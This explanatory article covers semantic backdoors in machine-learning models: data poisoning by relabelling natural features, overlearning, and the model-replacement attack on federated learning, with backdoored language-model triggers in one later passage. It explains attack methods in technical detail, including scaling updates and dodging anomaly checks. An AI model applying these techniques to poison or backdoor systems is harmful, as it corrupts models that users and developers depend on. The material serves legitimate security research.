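# Semantic backdoors: attacks on machine-learning models that use natural features as triggers

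## What a semantic backdoor is

A semantic backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model so that a natural feature of an ordinary input triggers an output the attacker chose. The usual example is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes. An attacker who can change some of its training labels marks every green car as a frog. The trained model still sorts most pictures correctly, including cars of other colours, but it classifies green cars as frogs. The attack is called "semantic" because its trigger is something meaningful in the scene, such as the colour of a car, so the attacker doesn't have to edit any photographs. Most other backdoors are triggered by a pattern that someone has added to the image.

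### Learning from labelled examples

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, a picture goes in as a list of pixel values $x$, and a list of probabilities $F_\Theta(x)$ comes out, one for each class. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Training starts from $S$ pictures $x_i$, each with a label $z_i$, and searches for the parameters $\Theta$ that make the total error smallest:

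$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. Nothing in the formula refers to what the picture really shows, so training adjusts the parameters towards a wrong label just as it would towards a right one. Afterwards the developer usually checks the model on a validation set of pictures held back from training, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

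Data poisoning means changing a model's training data, or just the labels, to change what the model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which the developer can usually see in the accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger.

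### The patch backdoor

In ordinary software, a backdoor is code that an intruder hides in a program so that, for example, a secret password grants access. The program behaves normally for everyone else. In 2017, two groups, including Gu and colleagues, applied the idea to machine-learning models.

They began with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and trained the network again. The error rate on unaltered digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on a picture of a stop sign. The model classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as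 speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained only on clean data.

This is a patch backdoor, which is set off by an artificial pattern that someone has to add to the input. A validation test misses it because no picture in the validation set carries the patch. Gu and colleagues also made sure that the corner pixel was dark in every clean image, so that the digit backdoor could not go off by accident. A semantic backdoor can go off by accident, because its trigger, such as a green car, appears in ordinary scenes that the attacker doesn't control.

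### The formal definition

The other group of 2017 supplied the vocabulary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, described an attacker by a target label, a key and a function that generates inputs from the key. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, took over this triple, which they write as $(t, k, G)$, and narrowed it to define the semantic backdoor. Its parts are:

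- $t$, the target label: the wrong answer that the attacker wants, such as "frog". The class that goes with it is the target class.
- $k$, the key: whatever sets off the backdoor. In a semantic backdoor this is the trigger feature, such as green paint on a car.
- $G$, the generating function: a procedure that starts from the key and yields a set of inputs, $G(k)$, on which the backdoor should work.

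The attacker wants $\Pr(N(i) = t)$ to be high for every input $i$ in $G(k)$, where $N$ is the trained model. This is true of any backdoor, semantic or not. One of Chen and colleagues' keys $k$ was a particular pair of reading glasses, and $G(k)$ consisted of pictures of people wearing them.

Sun and colleagues add two conditions. The first is $K \subset F$, which means that the keys available to the attacker, $K$, must all come from the natural features of the inputs, $F$. The second is that $G$ does not modify any input, so it now selects pictures instead of making them. For the key "green car", $G(k)$ is the set of pictures that contain a green car.

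To carry out the attack, the attacker finds the training pictures with the chosen feature, changes their labels to $t$ and changes nothing else. In Sun and colleagues' account, she has no direct access to the model and need not know its architecture or how its owner will train it. She does nothing once the model is in use. Their running example uses handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with every 8 on a blue background labelled 3. The resulting model had an accuracy of 98.2% on clean digits and classified 98.3% of the blue-background 8s as 3s.

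A natural feature can be anything visible in the picture that the attacker's selected inputs share, even if it is not a property of the object that the model has to classify. Sun and colleagues' other triggers include horizontal stripes on a T-shirt, grass around a kangaroo, and good lighting on a hand signing the letter A.

The triple $(t, k, G)$ does not specify the true class of the selected inputs. In their experiments, however, Sun and colleagues always select inputs from one class, the victim class. This is cars in the green-car attack and eights in the blue-background attack. The attacker wants only inputs from the victim class to be misclassified, but the training formula does not enforce this. A model that has learned to classify green cars as frogs may also classify a green lorry as a frog. This is an unintended activation, in which an input outside the victim class has the trigger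 feature, or one resembling it, and receives the target class. It can happen when the model overlearns the feature.

### Measuring success, and why the feature should be rare

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test data. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger feature that receive the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, write them as

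$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\mathrm{tgt}}\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $y_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ the attacker's label, and $T$ an operation that applies the trigger $\tau$ to a test picture $x$.

The second formula fits patch backdoors better than semantic ones. An experimenter can stamp a patch on every picture in the test set and so get as many trials as there are pictures. With a semantic backdoor there is no $T$ to apply. The experimenter has to find test pictures that already have the feature and take the share of those that receive the target class:

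$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x) = t \mid x \text{ has feature } k\right]$$

If the feature is rare, a success rate of 100% may be based on only a handful of pictures.

Attackers prefer rare features because misclassifying them barely changes a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are cars and 20 are green cars. If the model classifies all 20 green cars as frogs and is otherwise unchanged, its accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. If the attacker instead chose a feature shared by 900 of the cars, accuracy could fall by as much as nine points, and the developer would probably never deploy the model. A rare feature also means that the attacker has fewer labels to change and that fewer users might discover the fault by accident, but the backdoor seldom activates.

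Sun and colleagues trained 14 models with semantic backdoors, and attack success rates ranged from 83% to 100%. Clean accuracy ranged from one percentage point above that of a comparable clean model to four points below it. A developer with a clean model for comparison might well notice a four-point drop, but a developer who has only the poisoned model can't make that comparison.

### What the attacker has to touch

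Semantic backdoors are easy to confuse with several neighbouring attacks. What separates them is mostly the point at which the attacker has to intervene.

| Attack | During training | When the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Nothing | Alters each input |
| Patch backdoor | Adds a pattern to some inputs, usually with a wrong label | Adds the pattern to the input |
| Physical trigger | Supplies wrongly labelled photographs that show a chosen object | Someone wears or places the object |
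| Semantic backdoor | Changes labels, or adds unedited inputs under the target label | Nothing |

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The model itself need not have been tampered with. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) explain that an adversarial example exploits the existing boundaries a model draws between classes, whereas a backdoor attack moves them.

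Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that pixel-pattern backdoors are strictly weaker than adversarial examples. An attacker who uses a pixel pattern has to poison the model during training and then modify the input as well. But an attacker who can modify inputs doesn't need to poison the model, since an adversarial example would fool an unpoisoned model just as well. This objection doesn't apply to semantic backdoors, which work on inputs the attacker never modifies, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues call them "strictly more powerful" than pixel patterns.

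Their example is a model in cars that recognises road signs. An attacker wants it to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign, but can't control the images the cars' cameras take. The attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to do this with adversarial examples. With a semantic backdoor, every car that runs the model makes the mistake wherever the advertisement already hangs.

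The argument is convincing about access, but "strictly" goes too far. First, a patch can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Second, a patch lets the attacker choose which stop sign the model misreads, and when. A semantic backdoor removes that choice because the model fails wherever the feature appears and nowhere else.

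Physical triggers lie between the two. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They then trained face-recognition models to identify anyone wearing a given object as one chosen person. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects worked at least 98% of the time on one common type of network. Clip-on earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the models relied little on the edges of the face. The images needed no digital editing, but someone had to wear the object both for the training photographs and to set off the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns as a semantic trigger. On the stricter view it is a physical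 trigger, because it appears only when the attacker arranges it.

The attack most closely related to a semantic backdoor is subpopulation poisoning, which NIST classifies as targeted poisoning. The attacker corrupts the training data for a subgroup of inputs, in some versions by flipping labels, and the model also makes errors on new members of that subgroup. When the subgroup is "green cars" and the new label is always "frog", the two attacks are the same. They overlap only partly, because a subpopulation can also be a cluster that an algorithm finds in a model's internal representation of the data, and that cluster may not match any feature a person could name.

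### Three uses of the term

Papers use "semantic backdoor" in more than one sense. In the first, the attacker relabels a natural subgroup of a class, such as green cars or eights on a blue background. The images are already in the dataset, and the attacker overwrites their correct labels.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently. The attacker leaves the original dataset $D$ unchanged and adds a set $B$ of out-of-distribution pictures, which are pictures of a kind that the clean training data does not contain. All the pictures in $B$ carry the target label, and the model trains on $D \cup B$. To poison a model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, Berta and colleagues picked one class and added to it a group of related categories from another collection, CIFAR-100. For a second task,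 they took the added pictures from an unrelated class of the large image collection ImageNet.

This version has no victim class, because a picture of something outside the ten classes has no correct label. The attacker still wants to preserve clean accuracy, so they choose foreign pictures that overlap as little as possible with the original task. In Berta and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones. They assigned backdoor pictures to the target class about as reliably as they classified ordinary pictures, while clean models did so only at chance level.

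The attacker also differs between the two versions. Anyone who can tamper with part of the training data can change labels. An outsider would find it harder to slip in a batch of pictures unrelated to the task, so Berta and colleagues assume that whoever trains the model plants the backdoor deliberately. Both versions still meet the two conditions of Sun and colleagues' definition, since the trigger is natural and nobody modifies an input. The billboard in the road-sign example is closer to the second version, because an advertisement is not a road sign of any class.

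In the third use, the attacker edits images to add a realistic object or attribute. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) gave an image-editing model instructions such as "add black sunglasses to this person" and used the results to poison a hair-colour classifier. The triggers in *FIDA* (2026), an attack on face-recognition systems, are subtle changes to eyebrows or makeup. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Types of Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of a ball added to a picture of a dog. In all of these, "semantic" means that the trigger looks like it belongs in the scene, unlike a coloured square in a corner.

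Editing the trigger into a photograph is reasonable to study, but it breaks the condition that nobody modifies the input. Herath and colleagues could keep the original photograph beside the edited copy and train the model to tell the two apart. An attacker who relies on unedited pictures has no such pairs and must use whatever examples exist. A high success rate with edited sunglasses is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack with relabelled pictures of green cars would work.

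From here on, "semantic backdoor" covers both relabelled subgroups and foreign samples, with a note on which is meant where the difference matters. The term excludes attacks that edit their images.

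## Pointy-eared dogs labelled as cats: how a feature is overlearned

A poisoned model can classify a green lorry as a frog without the attacker intending it. The attacker relabelled green cars, and every lorry in the training data kept its correct label. An illustrative example with cats and dogs, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how wrong labels on one group of pictures can change a model's answers for another group.

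### Relabelling 100 dogs

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs. All the cats and 100 of the dogs have pointy ears, while the other 900 dogs have floppy ears. Two simple rules would separate most of these animals. The ear rule classifies anything with pointy ears as a cat and anything else as a dog. The body rule classifies animals by body shape alone.

With correct labels, the ear rule gets all 1,000 cats and the 900 floppy-eared dogs right, which is 1,900 of 2,000 photographs, or 95%. The body rule gets all 2,000 right. An attacker then relabels the 100 pointy-eared dogs as cats, changing 5% of the labels and none of the photographs. The ear rule now matches every label. The body rule still classifies those 100 animals as dogs, so it matches only 95%.

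The attacker needs to change only a few labels because the rule that pointy-eared animals are cats was already nearly correct. The pointy-eared dogs were the only counterexamples in the training data, and relabelling them as cats makes them fit the rule.

An attacker may not be able to reach every pointy-eared dog. If they relabel a fraction $r$ of the 100, the share of labels that each rule matches is

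$$\text{ear rule: } \frac{1900 + 100r}{2000} = (95 + 5r)\%, \qquad \text{body rule: } \frac{2000 - 100r}{2000} = (100 - 5r)\%$$

The two rules fit equally well at $r = 0.5$, where each matches 97.5% of the labels. Below that point the body rule fits better. A neural network isn't confined to these two rules, but if it can pick out pointy-eared dogs as a group, its loss is lowest when it gives them a probability $r$ of being cats, so "cat" becomes its top answer only when $r$ exceeds one half. This is why correctly labelled examples of a rare feature can weaken an attack. A network could also memorise the relabelled photographs one by one, but the attack would then fail, because that wouldn't lead it to misclassify new pointy-eared dogs.

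Relabelling of this kind works on real photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched collections such as ImageNet for pictures that happen to show a second object next to the labelled one. They relabelled those pictures and trained models on them, and the models behaved like ones trained on hand-built backdoor datasets.

### One fox, then 200

A fox has pointy ears and a body closer to a dog's than a cat's. The model has no class for foxes, so it can't be right, but the rule it has learned determines which mistake it makes. The body rule would probably classify the fox as a dog, whereas the ear rule classifies it as a cat. The attacker changed only the labels of dogs, but this also changed how the model classifies an animal that appears nowhere in the training data. This is an unintended activation, and the ear rule would cause the same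 one for a horse.

The attacker would do better with a narrower rule that classifies an animal as a cat if it has either a cat's body or a dog's body with pointy ears. This rule classifies pointy-eared dogs as cats, as the attacker wants, but not horses. However, the narrower rule and the ear rule both match 100% of the labels on the relabelled photographs, so the data provides no basis for choosing between them.

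Now suppose the developer adds 200 correctly labelled photographs of foxes as a third class. The body rule and the narrower rule can both fit the new class, because a fox has its own body shape. The ear rule labels all 200 foxes as cats, because foxes also have pointy ears, so it matches 2,000 of the 2,200 labels.

| Rule | Correct labels | 100 dogs relabelled as cats | Relabelled dogs plus 200 foxes |
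|---|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 2,000 of 2,200 (90.9%) |
| Body only | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 2,100 of 2,200 (95.5%) |
| Cat's body, or dog's body with pointy ears | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 2,200 of 2,200 (100%) |

Of the three, only the narrower rule now fits every label, so a model that keeps training until it matches its labels has to learn that rule or something equivalent. Correctly labelled counterexamples therefore limit the spread of the backdoor but don't remove it, because the model still labels pointy-eared dogs as cats. The foxes also don't prevent mistakes on every other animal. A wolf's body is so close to a dog's that the narrower rule would probably classify a wolf as a cat.

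Some datasets already contain counterexamples. In the attack that labels eights on a blue background as threes, any correctly labelled sevens on blue backgrounds serve the same purpose as the foxes, because a model that learned "blue background means 3" would misclassify all of those sevens.

The spread to other animals doesn't change how much test accuracy the model loses when the attacker chooses a common feature. On a clean test set with the same mix of cats and dogs, a model with the backdoor gets the pointy-eared dogs wrong and scores 95%, while a clean model could score 100%. The loss is five points whether the model has learned the ear rule or the narrower one, because the test set contains no foxes and the only errors are the ones the attacker intended. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) states the general constraint that a model can't do well at both the ordinary task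 and the backdoor unless inputs with the trigger feature are a small subset.

### Why training favours the simpler rule

The ear rule and the narrower rule fit the relabelled photographs equally well. In such cases, trained networks tend to use the simpler feature. Their general preference for simple functions is called simplicity bias. Researchers call a feature like the ears a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the class.

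In 2020, Shah and colleagues tested which of two equally predictive features a network learns, in an experiment that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small colour picture. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping in a different picture did not change their answers. The result was the same with larger networks, ensembles of several networks and training on adversarial examples.

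The bias seems to be partly built in. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as present even before training and links it to networks' ability to generalise from limited data. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work that found the bias in networks with random weights and attributed it to the activation functions, the simple operations that each unit applies to its input. It also cites Shah and colleagues, who found that networks prefer an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. If this were always true, adding foxes would do little to help.

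A more recent account suggests that it depends on the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a problem of compression. Imagine sending all the training labels to someone who already has the pictures. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels, and then the extra information needed wherever the rule predicts badly. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

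$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_{p}\left[L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x\right)\right]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule $p$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender needs because the rule's probabilities $p_x$ differ from the true ones $p^*_x$. The number of bits needed to describe the rule is fixed, but the total number of extra bits due to its errors grows with the amount of data. A crude but short rule therefore gives a shorter total message on a small dataset, while a longer, more accurate rule does so on a large one.

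A rule that gives the correct label a probability $q$ needs $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode that label. There are 1,100 animals with pointy ears, and when all the labels are correct, the best the ear rule can do is give each of these animals a 10 in 11 chance of being a cat. It then needs 0.14 bits for every cat and 3.46 bits for every pointy-eared dog, or about 483 bits in total. The body rule makes no errors, so its total under the formula is lower if its description is less than 483 bits longer than that of the ear rule. With twice as many photographs in the same proportions, this margin would double.

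After the relabelling, the ear rule makes no errors. If it is also the shortest rule, the learner will prefer it however much data it gets with the same wrong labels. The 200 foxes bring the ear rule's code length back up to about 805 bits, so the learner may choose the narrower rule instead. Five foxes would add only about 46 bits. If the narrower rule takes more than 46 extra bits to describe, those few counterexamples won't be enough to stop the label from spreading.

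Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Its shape determined the answer, and its colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. To find out which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour. With more examples they switched to shape, and they needed fewer examples to switch when colour was less reliable. In another version, each image also carried one of many arbitrary patterns along its edge. The patterns predicted the label even better than shape did, but a network had to memorise them. Given enough data, the networks relied on the patterns instead of shape. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features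 had a correlation of 0.976.

This is good evidence that counterexamples can push a network towards a more complicated rule, but it comes from an artificial task. The theory also compares rules that use entirely separate features, whereas the narrower rule for dogs combines two features. Marty and colleagues expect real networks to blend features that each predict part of the answer. Even in their own experiments, the networks shifted gradually rather than switching suddenly as the theory predicts.

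The cat and dog example also assumes that ears are simpler than bodies, which may be false for a real network. Marty and colleagues count a rule as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Rules based on colour or background texture often qualify. A rule based on a small detail like the shape of an ear might not, in which case the network could learn the narrower rule directly, without changing how it labels foxes.

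### Measurements of spread

When a semantic backdoor is made by relabelling a natural subgroup, such as green cars, its spread to other classes is still mostly inferred rather than measured. Sun and colleagues' attack success rates count only inputs from the victim class, so they don't show how many green lorries would be classified as frogs. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lilith* that most backdoor studies likewise leave open whether an unseen trigger would work, because they test only the trigger used in training or planned variations of it. However, measurements from related attacks mostly fit the overlearning account.

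The closest evidence comes from Berta and colleagues, who studied an attack that adds foreign pictures to a class. The training data for one of their models included fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". They then showed the poisoned models other foreign pictures, which the attack had not used, and counted how many the models assigned to each class. Many of the models tended to assign foreign pictures in general to the poisoned class, which behaved "almost like an OOD-detector class".

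The foxes suggest that the model may have learned a broader rule than "fruit or vegetable". The only foreign pictures in the training data were the poisoned ones, and they all had the same label. The rule "unlike anything in the ten classes" fits those labels equally well and may be easier to learn. Berta and colleagues report the pattern without testing its cause. They also found that clean models put far more foreign pictures in some classes than in others, so not every foreign picture in a poisoned class is there because of the attack.

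Physical triggers provide actual rates. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, describe an attacker who makes faint changes to a few photographs of one person, the target. After training on them, a face-recognition model identifies a second person, the victim, as the target whenever the victim wears a certain object. A 2024 version of the work, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks*, reports two kinds of accident:

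| | Fake beard | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim wears the trigger object (intended) | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Someone else wears the trigger object | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Victim wears a similar object | 50.8% | 0.7% |

The figures for other people wearing the object count true unintended activations, since those people are outside the victim class. The figures for similar objects measure how loosely the model has learned the trigger. Objects resembling the fake beard activated its backdoor about half the time, while substitutes for the sunglasses almost never activated theirs. The choice of similar objects was subjective, so a different selection could have produced quite different rates.

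The attacker in this study could also reduce unintended activations by adding a term to the attack's objective that pushed photographs of other people wearing the object away from the target class. This cut the rate from 12.5% to 3.9% for the beard and from 13.9% to 2.5% for the sunglasses, and the attack worked as well as before. Objects similar to the beard still activated the backdoor at nearly the same rate, 49.7%. As with the foxes and the wolf, counterexamples to one kind of unintended trigger did little to stop another. This attacker edits the training photographs, however, so the percentages can't be applied to an attack that changes only labels.

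In their 2020 study of physical triggers, Wenger and colleagues found that photographs with the trigger object activated many of the same neurons in the network as ordinary photographs did, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.86. They attribute this to the triggers being real objects, which a model may already represent from clean pictures. This could make it easier for a similar object to set off the backdoor, although the correlations don't measure that effect. Clean pictures might also have the opposite effect. If a model has a sunglasses trigger, correctly labelled photographs of people in ordinary eyeglasses could teach it not to respond to just anything worn over the eyes.

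A natural feature may be especially prone to spread because it never looks exactly the same twice. A patch is identical in every picture, so a network can memorise it. Dao and colleagues argue that a model has to learn something more general about a real object, whose size, angle and lighting vary. In one of their comparisons, the attacker mislabelled 27 pictures showing a cat with a tennis ball. Real photographs of the scene produced a backdoor that worked 73.0% of the time on new photographs, compared with 26.6% when the attacker pasted in a fixed image of the ball. Wenger and colleagues, however, found that digitally added sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well in training as real ones. They poisoned up to 40% of their data, rather than the roughly 0.2% in the tennis-ball experiment, which may explain the difference.

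A feature can also make a model mislabel images of other classes when the training data has not been poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) cites an experiment in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made models more likely to classify them as deer.

In text models, too, how widely a backdoor responds depends on its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers planted in language models by the same training procedure. One trigger mentioned an RFC, a type of internet standards document, and its backdoor also responded to related citations. The other backdoor responded to variants of its own trigger and almost nothing else.

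Requiring several words together narrows a trigger, much as requiring a dog's body narrows the ear rule. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), single-word triggers went off by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, depending on the model, while two-word triggers did so on 0.2% or 0.3%. Because the queries were a broad sample and weren't chosen to resemble the triggers, these low rates are only weak evidence of how often near misses would set them off.

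Counterexamples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a language model with instructions to answer in German produced sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on a few thousand of these sequences still answered in English. The experimenters then mixed in clean sequences for users with other names. When trained on the mixture, the second model answered in German if a prompt contained the name Michael, and in English for other names. The clean examples made the backdoor work, and made it narrow enough that other users would be unlikely to set it off by accident.

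## Green cars labelled as birds: the first experiments

The term "semantic backdoor" comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2018. They planted their backdoors through federated learning, a way for many participants to train one model without pooling their data. An attacker who joins has full control over only a small share of the training, so relabelling a few pictures of cars has little effect because the other participants' updates outweigh it. The study's main contribution was a way to overcome this problem.

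### How federated learning combines models

Smartphones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor without anyone revealing what they type. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Bilgin, 2021) describes how a central server runs this training in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current joint model to the participants. Each participant trains it further on their own data and sends back the result. The server then averages the returned models to get the joint model for the next round.

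In a large project, the server selects only some of the participants for each round. Let $n$ be the total number of participants and $m$ the number that the server selects. $G^t$ stands for the parameters of the joint model at the start of round $t$, and $L_i^{t+1}$ for the parameters that participant $i$ sends back. The averaging step is

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

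The difference $L_i^{t+1} - G^t$ is participant $i$'s update, the change they propose to each parameter. The server adds the updates and multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$. The global learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the joint model moves in one round. If $\eta = n/m$, the new joint model is the plain average of the returned models.

The server has no access to the training data, so nobody can check a participant's labels. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, the server can't inspect the individual models either. An attacker can therefore label their own pictures however they like and send back any model weights they choose, even ones that no training would have produced.

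### Dilution and replacement

Suppose the attacker only poisons their own data. They relabel their green cars as birds and train the joint model on this data to get $X$, a model with a working backdoor. When they submit $X$, the server multiplies their update by $\eta/n$. If $\eta/n$ is 1/100 and the other participants' changes cancel out, the joint model moves a hundredth of the way towards $X$. A parameter that is 0.50 in the joint model and 0.80 in $X$ would become 0.503. Honest participants can easily undo such a small shift in later rounds.

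Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked backwards from the result they wanted. They set the next joint model equal to $X$ in the averaging formula and solved for the attacker's submission, $\tilde{L}_m^{t+1}$:

$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The attacker can't calculate the last term, because it depends on what the other participants send. Late in training, however, the honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and largely cancel out. The attacker can then drop the term and submit

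$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \gamma\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

This technique is called model replacement. With a scaling factor $\gamma$ of 100, the attacker in the example submits $0.50 + 100 \times 0.30 = 30.5$ instead of 0.80. The server divides the excess of 30 by 100, and the parameter in the joint model becomes 0.80. The same happens to every other parameter, so the new joint model is almost identical to $X$. Because it also takes on $X$'s accuracy on ordinary inputs, the attacker trains $X$ on correctly labelled examples as well as relabelled ones.

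The attacker may not know $n$ or $\eta$, but a rough guess is enough. In a test where $n/\eta$ was 100, a scaling factor of 100 made the backdoor work every time in the next joint model. Smaller factors also gave high success rates, and larger ones didn't ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed how an attacker could train the submitted model to pass checks for abnormal submissions.

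### Three groups of cars

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, including 6,000 of cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the training pictures among 100 participants, and the server selected 10 participants in each round. To find triggers, the researchers looked for unusual features that some of the cars already had.

| Trigger feature | Pictures | Share of the 6,000 cars |
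|---|---|---|
| Green paint | 30 | 0.50% |
| Racing stripes | 21 | 0.35% |
| A striped wall behind the car | 12 | 0.20% |

The target class was "bird" for all three triggers. The data split gave only the attacker training pictures with the trigger feature. In the green-car test, the honest participants had many pictures of cars, but none of green ones.

In the first test, the server selected one malicious participant in a single round. The attack success rate, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, rose to nearly 100% as soon as the server averaged the models. It then declined unevenly over the following rounds as the honest participants kept training, with an early drop and a partial recovery. The model's accuracy on its ordinary task hardly changed.

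An attacker who stays in the project can renew the backdoor. The server selects ten of the 100 participants each round, so an attacker who controls one participant will be selected in about 10 of every 100 rounds. Averaged over 100 rounds, this attacker's success rate was as high as that of an attacker who controlled 20 participants but only poisoned their data. The second attacker would supply about two of the ten models in a typical round.

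For comparison, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the patch backdoor of Gu and colleagues in the same setting. Data poisoning failed. The joint model classified 10% of the patched pictures as birds, about what one would expect by chance, since a tenth of the pictures really were birds. Model replacement planted the patch backdoor, but the attacker needed 20,000 correctly labelled pictures to train $X$. With fewer, $X$ tended to classify most inputs as birds, whether or not they had the patch. An equal split of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would give each participant only 500, so this attacker would need a lot of extra data.

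### Why the striped walls outlasted the green cars

The backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than the one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the honest participants' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite what the model has learned about them.

No honest participant had a green car, but they had cars of other colours, and CIFAR-10 also has thousands of pictures of frogs and lorries, some of them green. Training on these pictures changes many of the parameters that a network uses to classify a green car, and the correctly labelled cars in particular make it more likely to classify a green car as a car again. Few other pictures show a car against a striped wall. If the network recognises that combination through parameters that matter for little else, honest training will seldom change them.

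The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three features can't establish it. The features also differ in how many pictures of each the attacker had and in how much of the picture each one fills. Stripes may also be easier for a network to learn than a shade of green.

### The opening of a sentence as a trigger

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the same method on a model that predicts the next word as someone types. The trigger was the beginning of an ordinary sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker wanted the model to suggest "delicious". The attacker writes the training sentences, but any user who later types the trigger words activates the backdoor. "Delicious" is a reasonable way to finish the sentence, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack. A restaurant owner could use such a backdoor as free advertising.

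The project had 80,000 participants, and the server selected 100 of them per round. One attack could plant ten sentences. The joint model then gave the attacker's word for each sentence at least 90% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

An attacker who controlled 8 of the 80,000 participants reached an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. That is high for this task, since even a clean model predicts the next word correctly only about 20% of the time. A server choosing at random would select one of those 8 participants about once in 100 rounds, so the backdoor had to last for many rounds without being renewed.

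Bagdasaryan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many participants an attacker would need to achieve the same result with data poisoning alone. In the later preprint versions, they give 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of participants, or 2,000, in the results section. In the first preprint, they give 4,000. Model replacement therefore needed 50, 250 or 500 times fewer participants, depending on which figure is right. Any of these would be a large advantage, but the often-quoted comparison of 8 with 400 isn't reliable.

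Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those inserted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to stay. Early in training, the model is learning the same common words from every participant, so their updates point in similar directions and overwrite the attacker's changes. Later the honest updates mostly cancel out, so they overwrite the backdoor less, and the attacker can justifiably drop the unknown term from the replacement formula.

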